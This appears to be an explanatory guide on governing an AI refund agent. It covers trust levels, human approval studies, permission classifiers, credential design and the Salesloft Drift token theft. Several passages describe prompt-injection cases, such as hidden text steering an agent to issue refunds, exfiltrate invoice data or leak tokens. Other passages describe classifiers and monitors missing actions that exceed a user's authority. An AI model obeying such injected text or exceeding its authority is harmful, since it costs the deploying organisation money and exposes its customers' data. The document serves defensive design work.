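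Two of the performance measures need more definition. Availability above 99.9 percent over eight weeks allows about 81 minutes of downtime. Suppose the order database returns errors, and the refund agent's *circuit breaker*, the control that halts the agent after repeated failures, stops it for two hours. The control has worked properly, but the agent misses the threshold unless the retailer excludes safety stops from the calculation. If the retailer counts them, staff who want the agent promoted have a reason to make the circuit breaker less sensitive.

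The accuracy measure is ambiguous too. The gate for promotion to Senior requires "accuracy" above 95 percent, while the description of the Junior level requires an *acceptance rate* above 95 percent. If a clerk approved every refund without reading it, the acceptance rate would be 100 percent, however accurate the agent was. Neither measure accounts for the size of an error. An agent that recommended 96 correct refunds of $10 and four wrong ones of $100 would be 96 percent accurate, but 29 percent of the money would go to the wrong claims.

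The rules for losing a level are shorter. In the Alliance's article, any "significant" incident automatically demotes a Principal agent, and Woodruff later extends this to agents in general. The article does not define "significant", or "critical" in the fourth gate, or specify how many levels the agent drops. The retailer might decide that a refund to the wrong customer returns the agent to Junior, and that any sign of a compromised credential returns it to Intern. The gates also don't cover a change of model, so the retailer needs its own rule that the agent must pass the tests again when its model changes.

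### Implementation in three phases

The Cloud Security Alliance estimates how long an organisation needs to build the controls, which it can do with open-source components:

| Phase | Target | Levels supported | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production in 2–3 weeks | Intern, Junior | Signed login tokens; structured logs; input checks; simple lists of permitted resources and actions; a circuit breaker |
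| 2 | Enterprise-ready in 4–6 weeks | Up to Senior | Access based on roles and attributes; anomaly detection; output filtering; rate limits; alerts |
| 3 | Full capability in 8–12 weeks | All four | Access rules written as testable code; enforcement at a gateway; continuous anomaly detection; links to the organisation's incident-response system |

The article also recommends working on one element a week, in this order: identity, data governance, behavioural monitoring, segmentation and incident response. This conflicts with the phases, because an organisation that followed both timetables would put its first agent into production in the second or third week, before it built resource boundaries in the fourth and a kill switch in the fifth. That might be tolerable for an Intern with access to harmless data, but not for a Junior agent that can carry out approved payments. It would be safer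 to build a basic version of all five elements before the agent handles its first live ticket.

The second phase would give the refund agent too little protection for Senior work. Its segmentation controls are role-based policies and rate limiting, so a retailer that built only what the table lists would limit the agent to 20 refunds a minute but not to $2,000 a day. The cumulative limit is among the 25 requirements, but it is easy to overlook because none of the three phases includes it. Gateway enforcement comes only in the third phase, although the article's section on segmentation recommends it for production deployments generally.

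The incident controls for the first phase include retrying a failed operation after a pause. Retrying is good practice for a lookup, but it could make the refund agent pay twice unless the retailer gives each refund a reference number that the payment system accepts only once.

### What the framework leaves to the implementer

ATF recommends rules that people can test and audit, but the Cloud Security Alliance's article does not prescribe a language for them. That is reasonable for a specification meant to work with any vendor's products, but it means one organisation may be unable to reuse another's rules, even if both follow ATF. The article recommends a gateway but does not require every tool call to pass through it. It also allows Senior agents to coordinate with others "within limits" but does not specify those limits.

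Contributors to the specification have noticed some of these gaps. According to Woodruff, a Microsoft team that built its Agent Governance Toolkit against ATF proposed adding a way to verify chains of delegation between agents, a record of which models and components an agent contains, and a method for calculating trust scores. The first and third proposals concern delegation and measurement, on which the article also gives little detail.

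Short definitions also give implementers a lot of room to decide what counts as compliance. ATF requires clear documentation of who owns an agent and who is responsible for its operation. Microsoft rates its toolkit as fully meeting this requirement because the software tracks which agent delegated authority to which, but that record need not name any employee. For the requirement to retrieve the reasons behind an agent's decisions, Microsoft relies largely on the reasons its policy engine attaches to its own decisions. For the limit on the impact of an individual action, it cites controls such as a maximum number of tool calls, which would not stop a single $10,000 refund.

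Microsoft describes its document as an internal self-assessment, not a certification or an audit. Its summary counts 18 requirements as fully met and seven as partly met, but its individual entries show 19 and six. The extra gap appears to be a weaker signing method in one edition of the software, which the assessment does not assign to any requirement. Two of the six partly met requirements matter for changing an agent's authority. The toolkit keeps its baselines of normal behaviour only in memory, so they are lost between sessions, and it has no single mechanism to coordinate a demotion across its controls. Microsoft still concludes that the toolkit meets every obligatory requirement for the Senior level. The assessment covers the 25 requirements but not the five gates, so it shows at most that the toolkit could support a Senior agent, and does not establish that any agent has reached that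 level.

The most detailed outside criticism comes from Charles Carrington, founder of Attribit-ID, who promotes a rival design. *The CSA Agentic Trust Framework* (Carrington, 2026) praises the levels and calls ATF the most operationally complete external specification available for governing agents. Its main objection is that ATF relies on monitoring behaviour, which detects a problem after the agent has acted. An agent influenced by injected text still has a valid credential, and anomaly detection gives only a probability that something is wrong. Carrington would put the agent on a network that blocks all outgoing traffic except through a proxy, a separate program that the agent cannot reach or disable.

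Carrington overlooks part of ATF in this objection. Lists of permitted actions and transaction limits can work before an action runs, as does a clerk's approval for a Junior agent. His argument that ATF does not require an enforcement layer is stronger. If a developer gives the refund agent a direct connection to the payment system, the gateway's rules will not apply to calls on that connection. His network design would block the connection, but it would not by itself stop the customer who hides instructions to refund ten of her old orders, because those calls use a payment tool that the agent is supposed to reach. The proxy would need the same rules about orders and amounts as any other enforcement point.

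Woodruff's article on the conference does not mention Carrington, but its argument that organisations should expect prevention to fail partly answers him. The Alliance's June papers also partly answer him by assigning runtime enforcement to AARM. An organisation that adopts ATF alone therefore has to supply its own runtime enforcement.

Carrington also points out that ATF assigns levels to individual agents and does not address short-lived sub-agents. A larger agent may create dozens of these, each lasting only seconds, which is too short to spend two weeks as an Intern. He suggests approving each *type* of sub-agent in advance, with a fixed scope and lifetime. This seems workable, and the retailer could apply it to any helper that the refund agent creates to read a long ticket.

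### The evidence so far

The Cloud Security Alliance's article describes one case, in which an unnamed healthcare IT operations team introduced an agent under ATF after an automated workflow with too many privileges caused a near miss. For two weeks the agent only read data, wrote summaries and flagged possible problems. Over the next four weeks it proposed fixes, which went ahead only after a person approved them. The team approved more than 95 percent of the recommendations without changes, and the article claims that work also became faster.

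Nobody outside the team can check this account, and its publisher has an interest in the framework. It omits the number of recommendations, so 95 percent could mean 19 out of 20 or 950 out of 1,000. The team measured incident rates and review effort, but the article reports neither. More importantly, the account ends while the agent is still a Junior. It may show that a team can work with the first two levels, but it provides no evidence about an agent that acts without prior approval, where ATF's gates matter most.

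Woodruff cites early adoption as further support. He writes that within 30 days of the February article, two organisations had built implementations he had not asked for. One was Microsoft's toolkit. In testing, 11 agents running at once generated over 7,000 policy decisions in 11 days, each in under a millisecond. This suggests the checks are fast, but the load was light, at about 58 decisions per agent per day. The refund agent at full speed would need 28,800 a day for its refunds alone. The decision times also don't show whether the decisions were correct.

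The other implementation came from Berlin AI Labs, which claimed 12 deployed services. Yami explains in *Implementing the Agentic Trust Framework* that the company built its own because ATF was published only as documentation, without running code or a way to test it against real agents. Woodruff takes the two projects as a sign that engineers could tell from the specification what to build. The projects do show interest, but both developers assessed their own work, and neither compared agents that went through the gates with agents that did not.

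There appears to be no independent evaluation of whether ATF reduces incidents. Certification would not settle that question, but it would mean that someone other than the developer checks the controls. When Carrington wrote his review, MassiveScale.AI had announced an assessment called ATF Verified and a third-party audit called ATF Certified, but both were still at the waiting-list stage. A free 30-question self-assessment is available, which Woodruff says takes half an hour. It can help an organisation find missing controls, but answering "yes" to a question does not show that a control works. Invicti, which sells security testing, points out that a well-governed agent can still use a vulnerable application.

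### The compliance table

Woodruff says organisations that implement ATF also build evidence of compliance with other rules. The Cloud Security Alliance's article supports this with a table that matches seven groups of controls to SOC 2 (an audit scheme for service providers), the security standard ISO 27001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act. For example, it matches action logging to Article 12 of the Act, on record-keeping. The article calls the table illustrative and notes that the Act does not explicitly address agents.

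The table wrongly matches incident response to Article 62 of the EU AI Act. The adopted Act covers the reporting of serious incidents in Article 73, and Article 62 now concerns support for smaller companies. The number probably comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, in which Article 62 covered incident reporting. The ISO 27001 column also uses codes from the 2013 edition, such as A.12.4.1 for event logging, but the 2022 edition renumbered the controls. A compliance officer can use the table to find the relevant topics but will need to take the numbers from the current texts.

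Even with correct numbers, the two sets of duties would not be equivalent. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. ATF's five incident-response requirements cover stopping an agent, cancelling its sessions, undoing its actions and reducing its autonomy, so an organisation could meet all five without reporting an incident.

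## Human approval and the evidence for raising authority

Before the retailer lets its refund agent pay claims without a clerk, it needs evidence that the agent decides them correctly. Much of the evidence used at ATF's gates comes from the stage at which people accept or reject the agent's proposals. That evidence is reliable only if the reviewers judge well, and studies from 2026 found that reviewers approve many requests they should have stopped.

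### When to ask

Each approval request takes some of a reviewer's attention, so an organisation should ask only where the answer matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which deny rules block some actions unconditionally, allow rules pass low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The designer sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do.

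Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' software, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand. If the figure is roughly right, requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would mean about one request per 125 calls.

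For the refund agent, the retailer has to sort actions by potential damage as well as reversibility, as the approval conditions in its table do. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the agent sends one for nearly every ticket. If the retailer sorted by reversibility alone, clerks would have to review almost everything.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. These rates are weak evidence by themselves, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless and deserve approval. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, but a plan gives them more to disagree with.

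An experiment gives better evidence of approval fatigue. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They stopped the command 13.6 percent of the time overall, with a rate of about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also comparing them with a product it sells.

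Two smaller studies from outside the company found that people reviewed requests more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. The table gives the results for reviewers who decided every request, using the plainest prompt in each study.

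| Study | Reviewers | Requests to stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |

The studies differ too much to compare strictly, but reviewers did worst where bad requests were rarest. Bad requests would probably be rare in a real refund queue too, so the retailer should not assume its clerks will do as well as the volunteers.

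People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, newer users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but a clerk who interrupts the refund agent after it has made a payment is too late to prevent that payment.

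### What the reviewer must see

People also approve bad requests because the prompt does not tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. Users had turned off the prompts in 80 reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

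Hossain and colleagues tested what a better approval prompt should include. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

Four groups of 20 volunteers each saw a different approval prompt. The group shown a short description of the action approved 55.0 percent of malicious requests. The rate was 43.3 percent for the group shown the exact details of the tool call, and 32.5 percent for the group also shown the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The fourth prompt linked the facts from the log in one statement of what the action would do, and its group approved 24.2 percent. Most of the reduction came from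 showing more facts. The further reduction from linking them is uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 points with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

With the better prompts, approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7 to 85.8 percent, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 20 refunds a minute would occupy 11 clerks full time, so good review is practical only for a small share of the agent's work.

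The statement of consequences came from a trusted record of tool calls, not from the agent's own account, which matters because an agent can give a convincing reason for a wrong action. The refund agent's approval screen should use the same kind of record. It might read: "Refund $80 to the original card. This is the customer's third refund in 30 days, $210 in total. No return on record." The customer's story belongs below that, labeled as a claim. If the system cannot establish a fact, the screen should show that.

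### What one approval covers

The safest approval covers one exact action. It applies only to a specific tool, order, amount and recipient, can be used once, and expires after a set time. Hossain and colleagues propose checking again if any detail changes after the review. So if a clerk approves $80 and the agent then submits $90, the enforcement point should treat it as a new request.

Approving a class of actions saves effort, but it works only if the class is narrow enough that every action in it is acceptable. "Refunds up to $50 on the sender's own orders, within $2,000 a day" may meet that standard. Programmers often approve much wider classes. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules let it run any Python or Node program, which is practically the same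 as allowing everything.

Session-wide approval is the riskiest kind because it covers actions that nobody has thought of yet. It may suit a disposable test machine, but in a refund session the agent reads text from strangers, and the approval would cover whatever that text induced it to do.

Yan shows that people find it hard to set rules for whole classes of action in advance. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the assistant was about to act. The assistant carried out 148 excessive actions in this group, and people had approved 133 of them. The share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group than among people who decided on every action separately.

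The categories were probably part of the problem. Three of the four contained both necessary and excessive actions, so a "never" rule for any of them would have blocked the assigned task. The fourth, access to private information, contained only excessive actions and received 10 of the 16 "never" rules. An organisation can set narrower rules by amount, recipient and record, and have the process owner set them before the agent starts. The study is also limited because its author decided which actions were excessive, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

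### Classifiers that decide in the user's place

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does not check file reads or edits inside the project. For most other actions, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier, and tool results, which might contain injected instructions. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a second stage reasons about them before blocking any. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software escalates to a person.

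Its published error rates vary enormously with the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Synthetic data theft, Anthropic | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers, Anthropic | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found that auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, compared with the company's figure of 17 percent. The test used requests where the user's aim was clear but the target or permissible scope was not. The miss rate was high partly because 36.8 percent of all state-changing actions were file edits that bypassed the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3 percent of those that exceeded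 the user's authority and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and do not regard it as contradicting the company's figure. That figure is also imprecise, since it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent.

Both sets of results suggest that judging consent is the difficult part. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated an earlier remark as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This is the same problem of approval scope, except that a model rather than a person extends the approval too far.

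Classifiers also face the reviewer's other problem, that a command's text does not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where one command ran a harmless tool and the other ran a tool that destroyed a protected file. With auto mode, 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6 percent without any approval. The paper's own system ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, had a separate model review the changes, and undid the command if that model rejected them. This reduced harm to 7.8 percent and blocked 1.0 percent of the harmless tasks. The experiment used other companies' models for the agent and the classifier, so it tests the design of auto mode more than Anthropic's product.

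A retailer cannot undo a card payment in this way, and Wu and colleagues accept that their method does not cover effects outside the sandbox. But the payment system could calculate the result of a refund without issuing it, and show the new daily total and the customer's remaining balance to whoever decides whether to approve it.

A stricter classifier reduces risk but may withhold permissions the agent needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests classifiers that choose an agent's permissions for a whole task. One model withheld a necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks. Another did so in 11 percent but left more residual risk.

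Adding a person behind the classifier would have helped little in the experiment with 1,053 testers. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers had stopped only six of those. Together they would have caught 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. Yan found something similar when a model reviewed the assistant's actions and referred all seven excessive ones to participants, who approved them 46 percent of the time. An organisation should deny actions it knows it will never want, rather than send them for approval.

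### Why an acceptance rate is not an accuracy rate

Let *a* be the share of the agent's proposals that are correct, and *m* the share of wrong proposals that the clerk approves. If the clerk approves every correct proposal, the acceptance rate is

*A* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*m*.

The acceptance rate equals the accuracy when *m* = 0 and is 100 percent for any agent when *m* = 1. If clerks missed wrong refunds as often as the testers missed dangerous commands, *m* would be about 0.864. An agent that was right only 64 percent of the time would have an acceptance rate of 95.1 percent, enough to pass a 95 percent threshold.

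The retailer can measure accuracy directly by having a second clerk decide a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's proposals. It can also estimate *m* by placing proposals it knows are wrong in the approval queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many the clerks approve. The second test stays useful after promotion because clerks will still review the larger refunds.

### How many cases a promotion needs

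The formula that gave the refund agent's possible fault rates, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, also gives the number of faultless cases a promotion needs. It still assumes that the cases are independent and typical, and that someone judged each decision correctly. For *p* = 5 percent, *n* rounds up to 59, so 59 faultless cases show, at 95 percent confidence, that accuracy is above 95 percent. Showing accuracy above 99 percent takes 299 faultless cases.

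Each error raises the number required:

| Errors in the sample | Cases to show accuracy above 95% | Cases to show accuracy above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

An agent that gets 96 of 100 cases right therefore has not shown that it is more than 95 percent accurate. Its one-sided lower bound, the lowest accuracy compatible with the result at this confidence, is about 91 percent. If it kept making errors at the same rate, it would need over 1,300 cases to raise the bound to 95 percent.

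Time in operation is poor evidence of accuracy if an agent handles few cases. At five claims a day, the refund agent would decide 280 claims in eight weeks, too few to show 99 percent accuracy even if it made no mistakes. A short record without incidents is also weak evidence. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate λ per week, the chance of none in eight weeks is e^(−8λ). This chance is 5 percent when λ = 0.37, so eight weeks without an incident is still compatible with a rate of about 19 incidents a year.

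The retailer also has to fix the sample size before testing starts and count every attempt. On a test of 20 cases, an agent must get all 20 right to score above 95 percent. An agent that is really 90 percent accurate has a 12 percent chance of doing that on one attempt and a 48 percent chance of doing it at least once in five.

### What a good record cannot show

The calculation is valid only if future cases resemble past ones, and an attacker deliberately sends cases that do not. A customer who finds wording that deceives the agent can reuse it and share it with others. The agent's success rate on ordinary tickets does not predict how often that wording will work.

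Attack tests provide useful evidence, but their results need careful interpretation. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the success rate for such attacks would be below about 0.4 percent. If repeated runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the limit would be 4.1 percent. The testers had optimised their attacks against an older model, so neither limit applies to attacks designed against the newest ones. With permission checks bypassed, the newest models still resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test shows little about what the classifier contributed.

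Even a large sample can miss rare errors. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 payments has a 74 percent chance of not appearing in 299. The refund agent's cap limits the loss from each such fault to $100. If an agent that can transfer $50,000 lost the whole sum once in 1,000 payments, the average loss would be $50 per payment. A hard limit on the amount protects against this from the first day, even if the agent has no track record.

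Promoting the agent can make its record out of date. While clerks review every claim, dishonest customers have some reason to hold back. Once they learn that the retailer pays claims up to $50 automatically, more of them may submit false ones, and the agent could then perform worse even though it hasn't changed.

### Re-testing and demotion

When the agent's model, instructions, tools or rules change, the retailer has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. The following rules are a cautious starting point:

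| Change | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Return the agent to prior approval; repeat the accuracy and attack tests |
| New instructions | Repeat both tests before release |
| New tool | Require approval for its use; test it in combination with the existing tools |
| Higher limit | Collect a new sample from the added range, such as refunds of $50 to $100 |
| New classifier or approval screen | Place known bad requests in the queue and measure how many get through |
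| Different customers or products | Draw a fresh sample of claims |

The retailer can re-test the agent without waiting another eight weeks if it keeps several hundred past tickets with verified answers and runs the new version on them with payments disabled. If the new version decides all of 299 randomly chosen tickets correctly, it meets the 99 percent standard for tickets of that kind. The developers must not use these tickets to adjust the agent's instructions, or the test will measure how well they fitted the agent to those tickets. The retailer should replace some of the tickets regularly and check a sample of live decisions before it restores the agent's old authority level.

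Demotion should need less evidence than promotion, because wrongly demoting an agent takes up some of the clerks' time, while wrongly keeping it at its level can lose money. Suppose the retailer verifies a fresh random sample of 100 decisions each week and demotes the agent after four or more errors. An agent that is still 99 percent accurate would fail this check in 1.8 percent of weeks, or about once a year. One that had fallen to 95 percent would fail in 74 percent of weeks, and one at 90 percent in 99 percent. A single serious error should still lead to immediate demotion.

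Returning a faulty agent to prior approval protects the retailer only to the extent that clerks catch its errors. If they catch one in seven, as the testers did, most wrong refunds will still go through. The retailer should also lower the agent's limits, for example from $100 to $20 a refund and from $2,000 to $200 a day, until it finds the cause of the errors.

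## Giving the agent an identity and limited credentials

The refund agent's tool call to the payment system includes a *credential*, data that a program presents to prove who it is or what it may do. If the retailer writes strict limits in a table but gives the agent an administrator's password, the agent has an administrator's access. The credential therefore has to match the agent's authority level.

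### Four ways to identify an agent

The retailer can give the agent a clerk's login, an account shared by several programs, its own identity, or an identity that also names the person it is acting for.

| Arrangement | Resulting access | What the log shows | What the retailer can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's own login | Everything the clerk may do | The clerk acted | The login, which also locks out the clerk |
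| Shared service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | The account acted | The account, which stops every program on it |
| Identity for the agent alone | What the retailer granted the agent | The agent acted | The agent's access, for all users at once |
| Agent identity that names the user | At most what both the agent and the user may do | The agent acted for this user | The agent's access for one user, or for all |

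Letting the agent use a clerk's login is the quickest option to set up, but it gives the agent all of the clerk's permissions, such as refunding $1,000 or changing delivery addresses. Nobody can then tell from the log which of them paid a $400 refund. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), which summarises a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, calls this impersonation. The white paper proposes *delegated authority* instead, where the agent receives a distinct credential proving that it may act for a particular user. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) adds that an agent often acts for many users at once. With borrowed logins, such an agent would have all of their access combined.

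A similar problem arises if the refund agent shares an account with a stock-control program. The account needs permission to change stock records, so an instruction hidden in a support ticket could lead the agent to change them.

An identity for the agent alone solves both problems, and the Agentic Trust Framework requires one for each running instance. However, the order database can't determine whose order the agent should be reading unless the request also names the user. This is simple for an assistant that reads an employee's calendar, because the employee is allowed to read it herself. It is harder for the refund agent, because customers aren't allowed to issue refunds, so the retailer has to treat the two sources of authority separately. The agent's right to pay refunds comes from the retailer, while the customer's identity restricts which orders the agent may open and refund. If a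 clerk approves a refund, the log should name the clerk as well.

Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization* points out that a record of an agent acting for a user does not prove that the user intended the action. Even a complete log entry would look the same if hidden text had steered the agent.

### How many organisations use borrowed identities

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of the respondents, 43 percent said their agents act through shared or generic service accounts, 31 percent under a human user's identity, 52 percent under an application's identity, and 36 percent under an identity dedicated to the agent. The answers overlap because many organisations use several of these arrangements.

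In the survey, 32 percent of organisations said they could distinguish the actions of agents from those of people "very clearly". The survey's best-known result, that 68 percent cannot clearly do so, includes everyone who gave any other answer. 69 percent agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, though only 25 percent agreed strongly. Many organisations can therefore probably reconstruct what happened, with some effort.

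Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents, commissioned and financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. The percentages count respondents, not agents, so a respondent with one agent on a shared account counts as much as a respondent with a hundred. 18 percent of respondents reported no use of agents. The survey is decent evidence that borrowed identities are common, but weak evidence of how much agent activity depends on them.

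In the survey, 43 percent of respondents said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent took between one and ten days of engineering work. Baron suggests that this makes a shared account or a long-lived credential a tempting shortcut. A third of respondents did not know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, and 9 percent said it did so rarely or never.

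### How a service issues and checks an access token

*OAuth* is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service without sharing the user's password. The program receives an *access token*, a string that it attaches to each request. A token can be limited by its *scope* (the types of operation it permits), its *audience* (the service that should accept it) and its *lifetime* (how long it remains valid).

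Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to agents' tools. The *client* is the program that hosts the agent, and the *authorisation server* issues tokens. Suppose a clerk uses an assistant that looks up orders through a tool server:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it and returns the address of a document that names the authorisation server. It may also name the scope the request needs, such as `orders:read`.
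2. The client reads the document, contacts the authorisation server and identifies itself.
3. The client generates a random secret. It opens the clerk's browser at the authorisation server and sends a fingerprint of the secret, the scope it wants and the address of the tool server.
4. The clerk logs in and approves the request. The authorisation server sends a code back to the client through the browser.
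5. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. Someone who intercepted only the code could not do this, because the authorisation server checks the secret against the fingerprint.
6. The client attaches the token to every request. The tool server checks that the token is valid, has not expired, was meant for this server and has the necessary scope.

The refund agent works without a person at a browser, so its host can prove the agent's own identity to the authorisation server and receive a token directly. Nobody sees a consent page, so the retailer must set the permitted scopes in advance.

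The tool server accepts an access token from whoever presents it, so a shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens. But a client may also hold a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief who steals it can keep getting new access tokens until it expires or someone revokes it. The document also requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for public clients, which are programs that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as an app on a user's laptop.

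The host can attach these tokens after the model has produced its tool call, so none of them needs to be in the model's input. If the host put a token there, an instruction hidden in a ticket could lead the agent to copy it into an email.

### What the MCP specification requires

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software. That revision makes authorisation optional, so a tool server can comply with MCP and still accept calls from anyone who can reach it. An organisation should not assume that a server that "supports MCP" also controls access. The OAuth procedure applies only to servers reached over HTTP. A server that exchanges text directly with a program on the same machine should take its credentials from the local environment.

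For servers that do support authorisation, several rules are mandatory:

- The client must name the intended tool server each time it requests authorisation or a token.
- The tool server must reject any token that was not issued for it.
- The client must use the secret and fingerprint described above, and must refuse to continue if the authorisation server does not support them.
- If the authorisation server includes its identity in its reply, the client must check it.

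The Agentic AI Foundation lists the last rule among the changes in the July revision. It protects a client that uses several authorisation servers, since an attacker may control one of them and try to make the client send it a code issued by a legitimate server. The first rule dates from June 2025, but WorkOS says that it and the audience check are still often omitted. The audience limit works only if the authorisation server supports it. The retailer can test this by requesting a token for one tool server and presenting it to another, which should refuse it.

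The rules on scope are looser. When a token lacks a scope, the tool server should name the missing one, and the client then requests a new token with its earlier scopes plus the new one. This saves repeated requests but tends to expand the agent's access as it works. If the tool server names no scope at the start, the client asks for every scope the server lists. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes this as compatible with least privilege, because the authorisation server and the user can decide what to grant. That seems optimistic, given how rarely the testers of Claude Code's permission prompts stopped a dangerous command. The retailer should set its authorisation server to refuse any scope outside a fixed set for the refund agent, and start each ticket with a new token.

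### Why a tool server must not pass tokens on

Suppose the refund agent calls the retailer's refund server, which enforces the $100 limit and then calls an outside payment provider. MCP forbids the server from forwarding the agent's token to the provider, even though that would be the easiest design. MCP's security guidance gives several reasons for this rule.

If the provider accepts the agent's token, anyone who holds the token can call the provider directly and bypass the refund server's limits on amount and rate. The provider's log may also list the payment under the wrong program, which makes an investigation harder. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others.

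The refund server should check the agent's token without passing it on, and use a separate token from the provider's authorisation server. A thief with the agent's token can then reach only the refund server, where the limits apply. However, the provider's log will name the refund server but not the agent, so the retailer should record the agent's request and the resulting payment under one reference number. The refund server's own token works for every customer, so if the server used it for any caller who asked, it would be a confused deputy. Preventing this is harder in a chain of agents, because each agent may pass a token to the next.

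### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections. The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub* reports the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated. An intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, from March to June 2025. The intruder also got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens.

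*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's first-hand report, describes how, from about 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems, then searched it for passwords and other credentials. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms both the theft and the revocation.

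FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, said in its alert *Salesloft Drift AI Supply Chain Attack* that the breach affected more than 700 organisations. Google had earlier told The Hacker News that a similar number were "potentially impacted" (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025), so the total may include some that lost no data. FINRA's alert attributes the token theft to phishing or similar deception, while Mandiant gives a different and more specific account.

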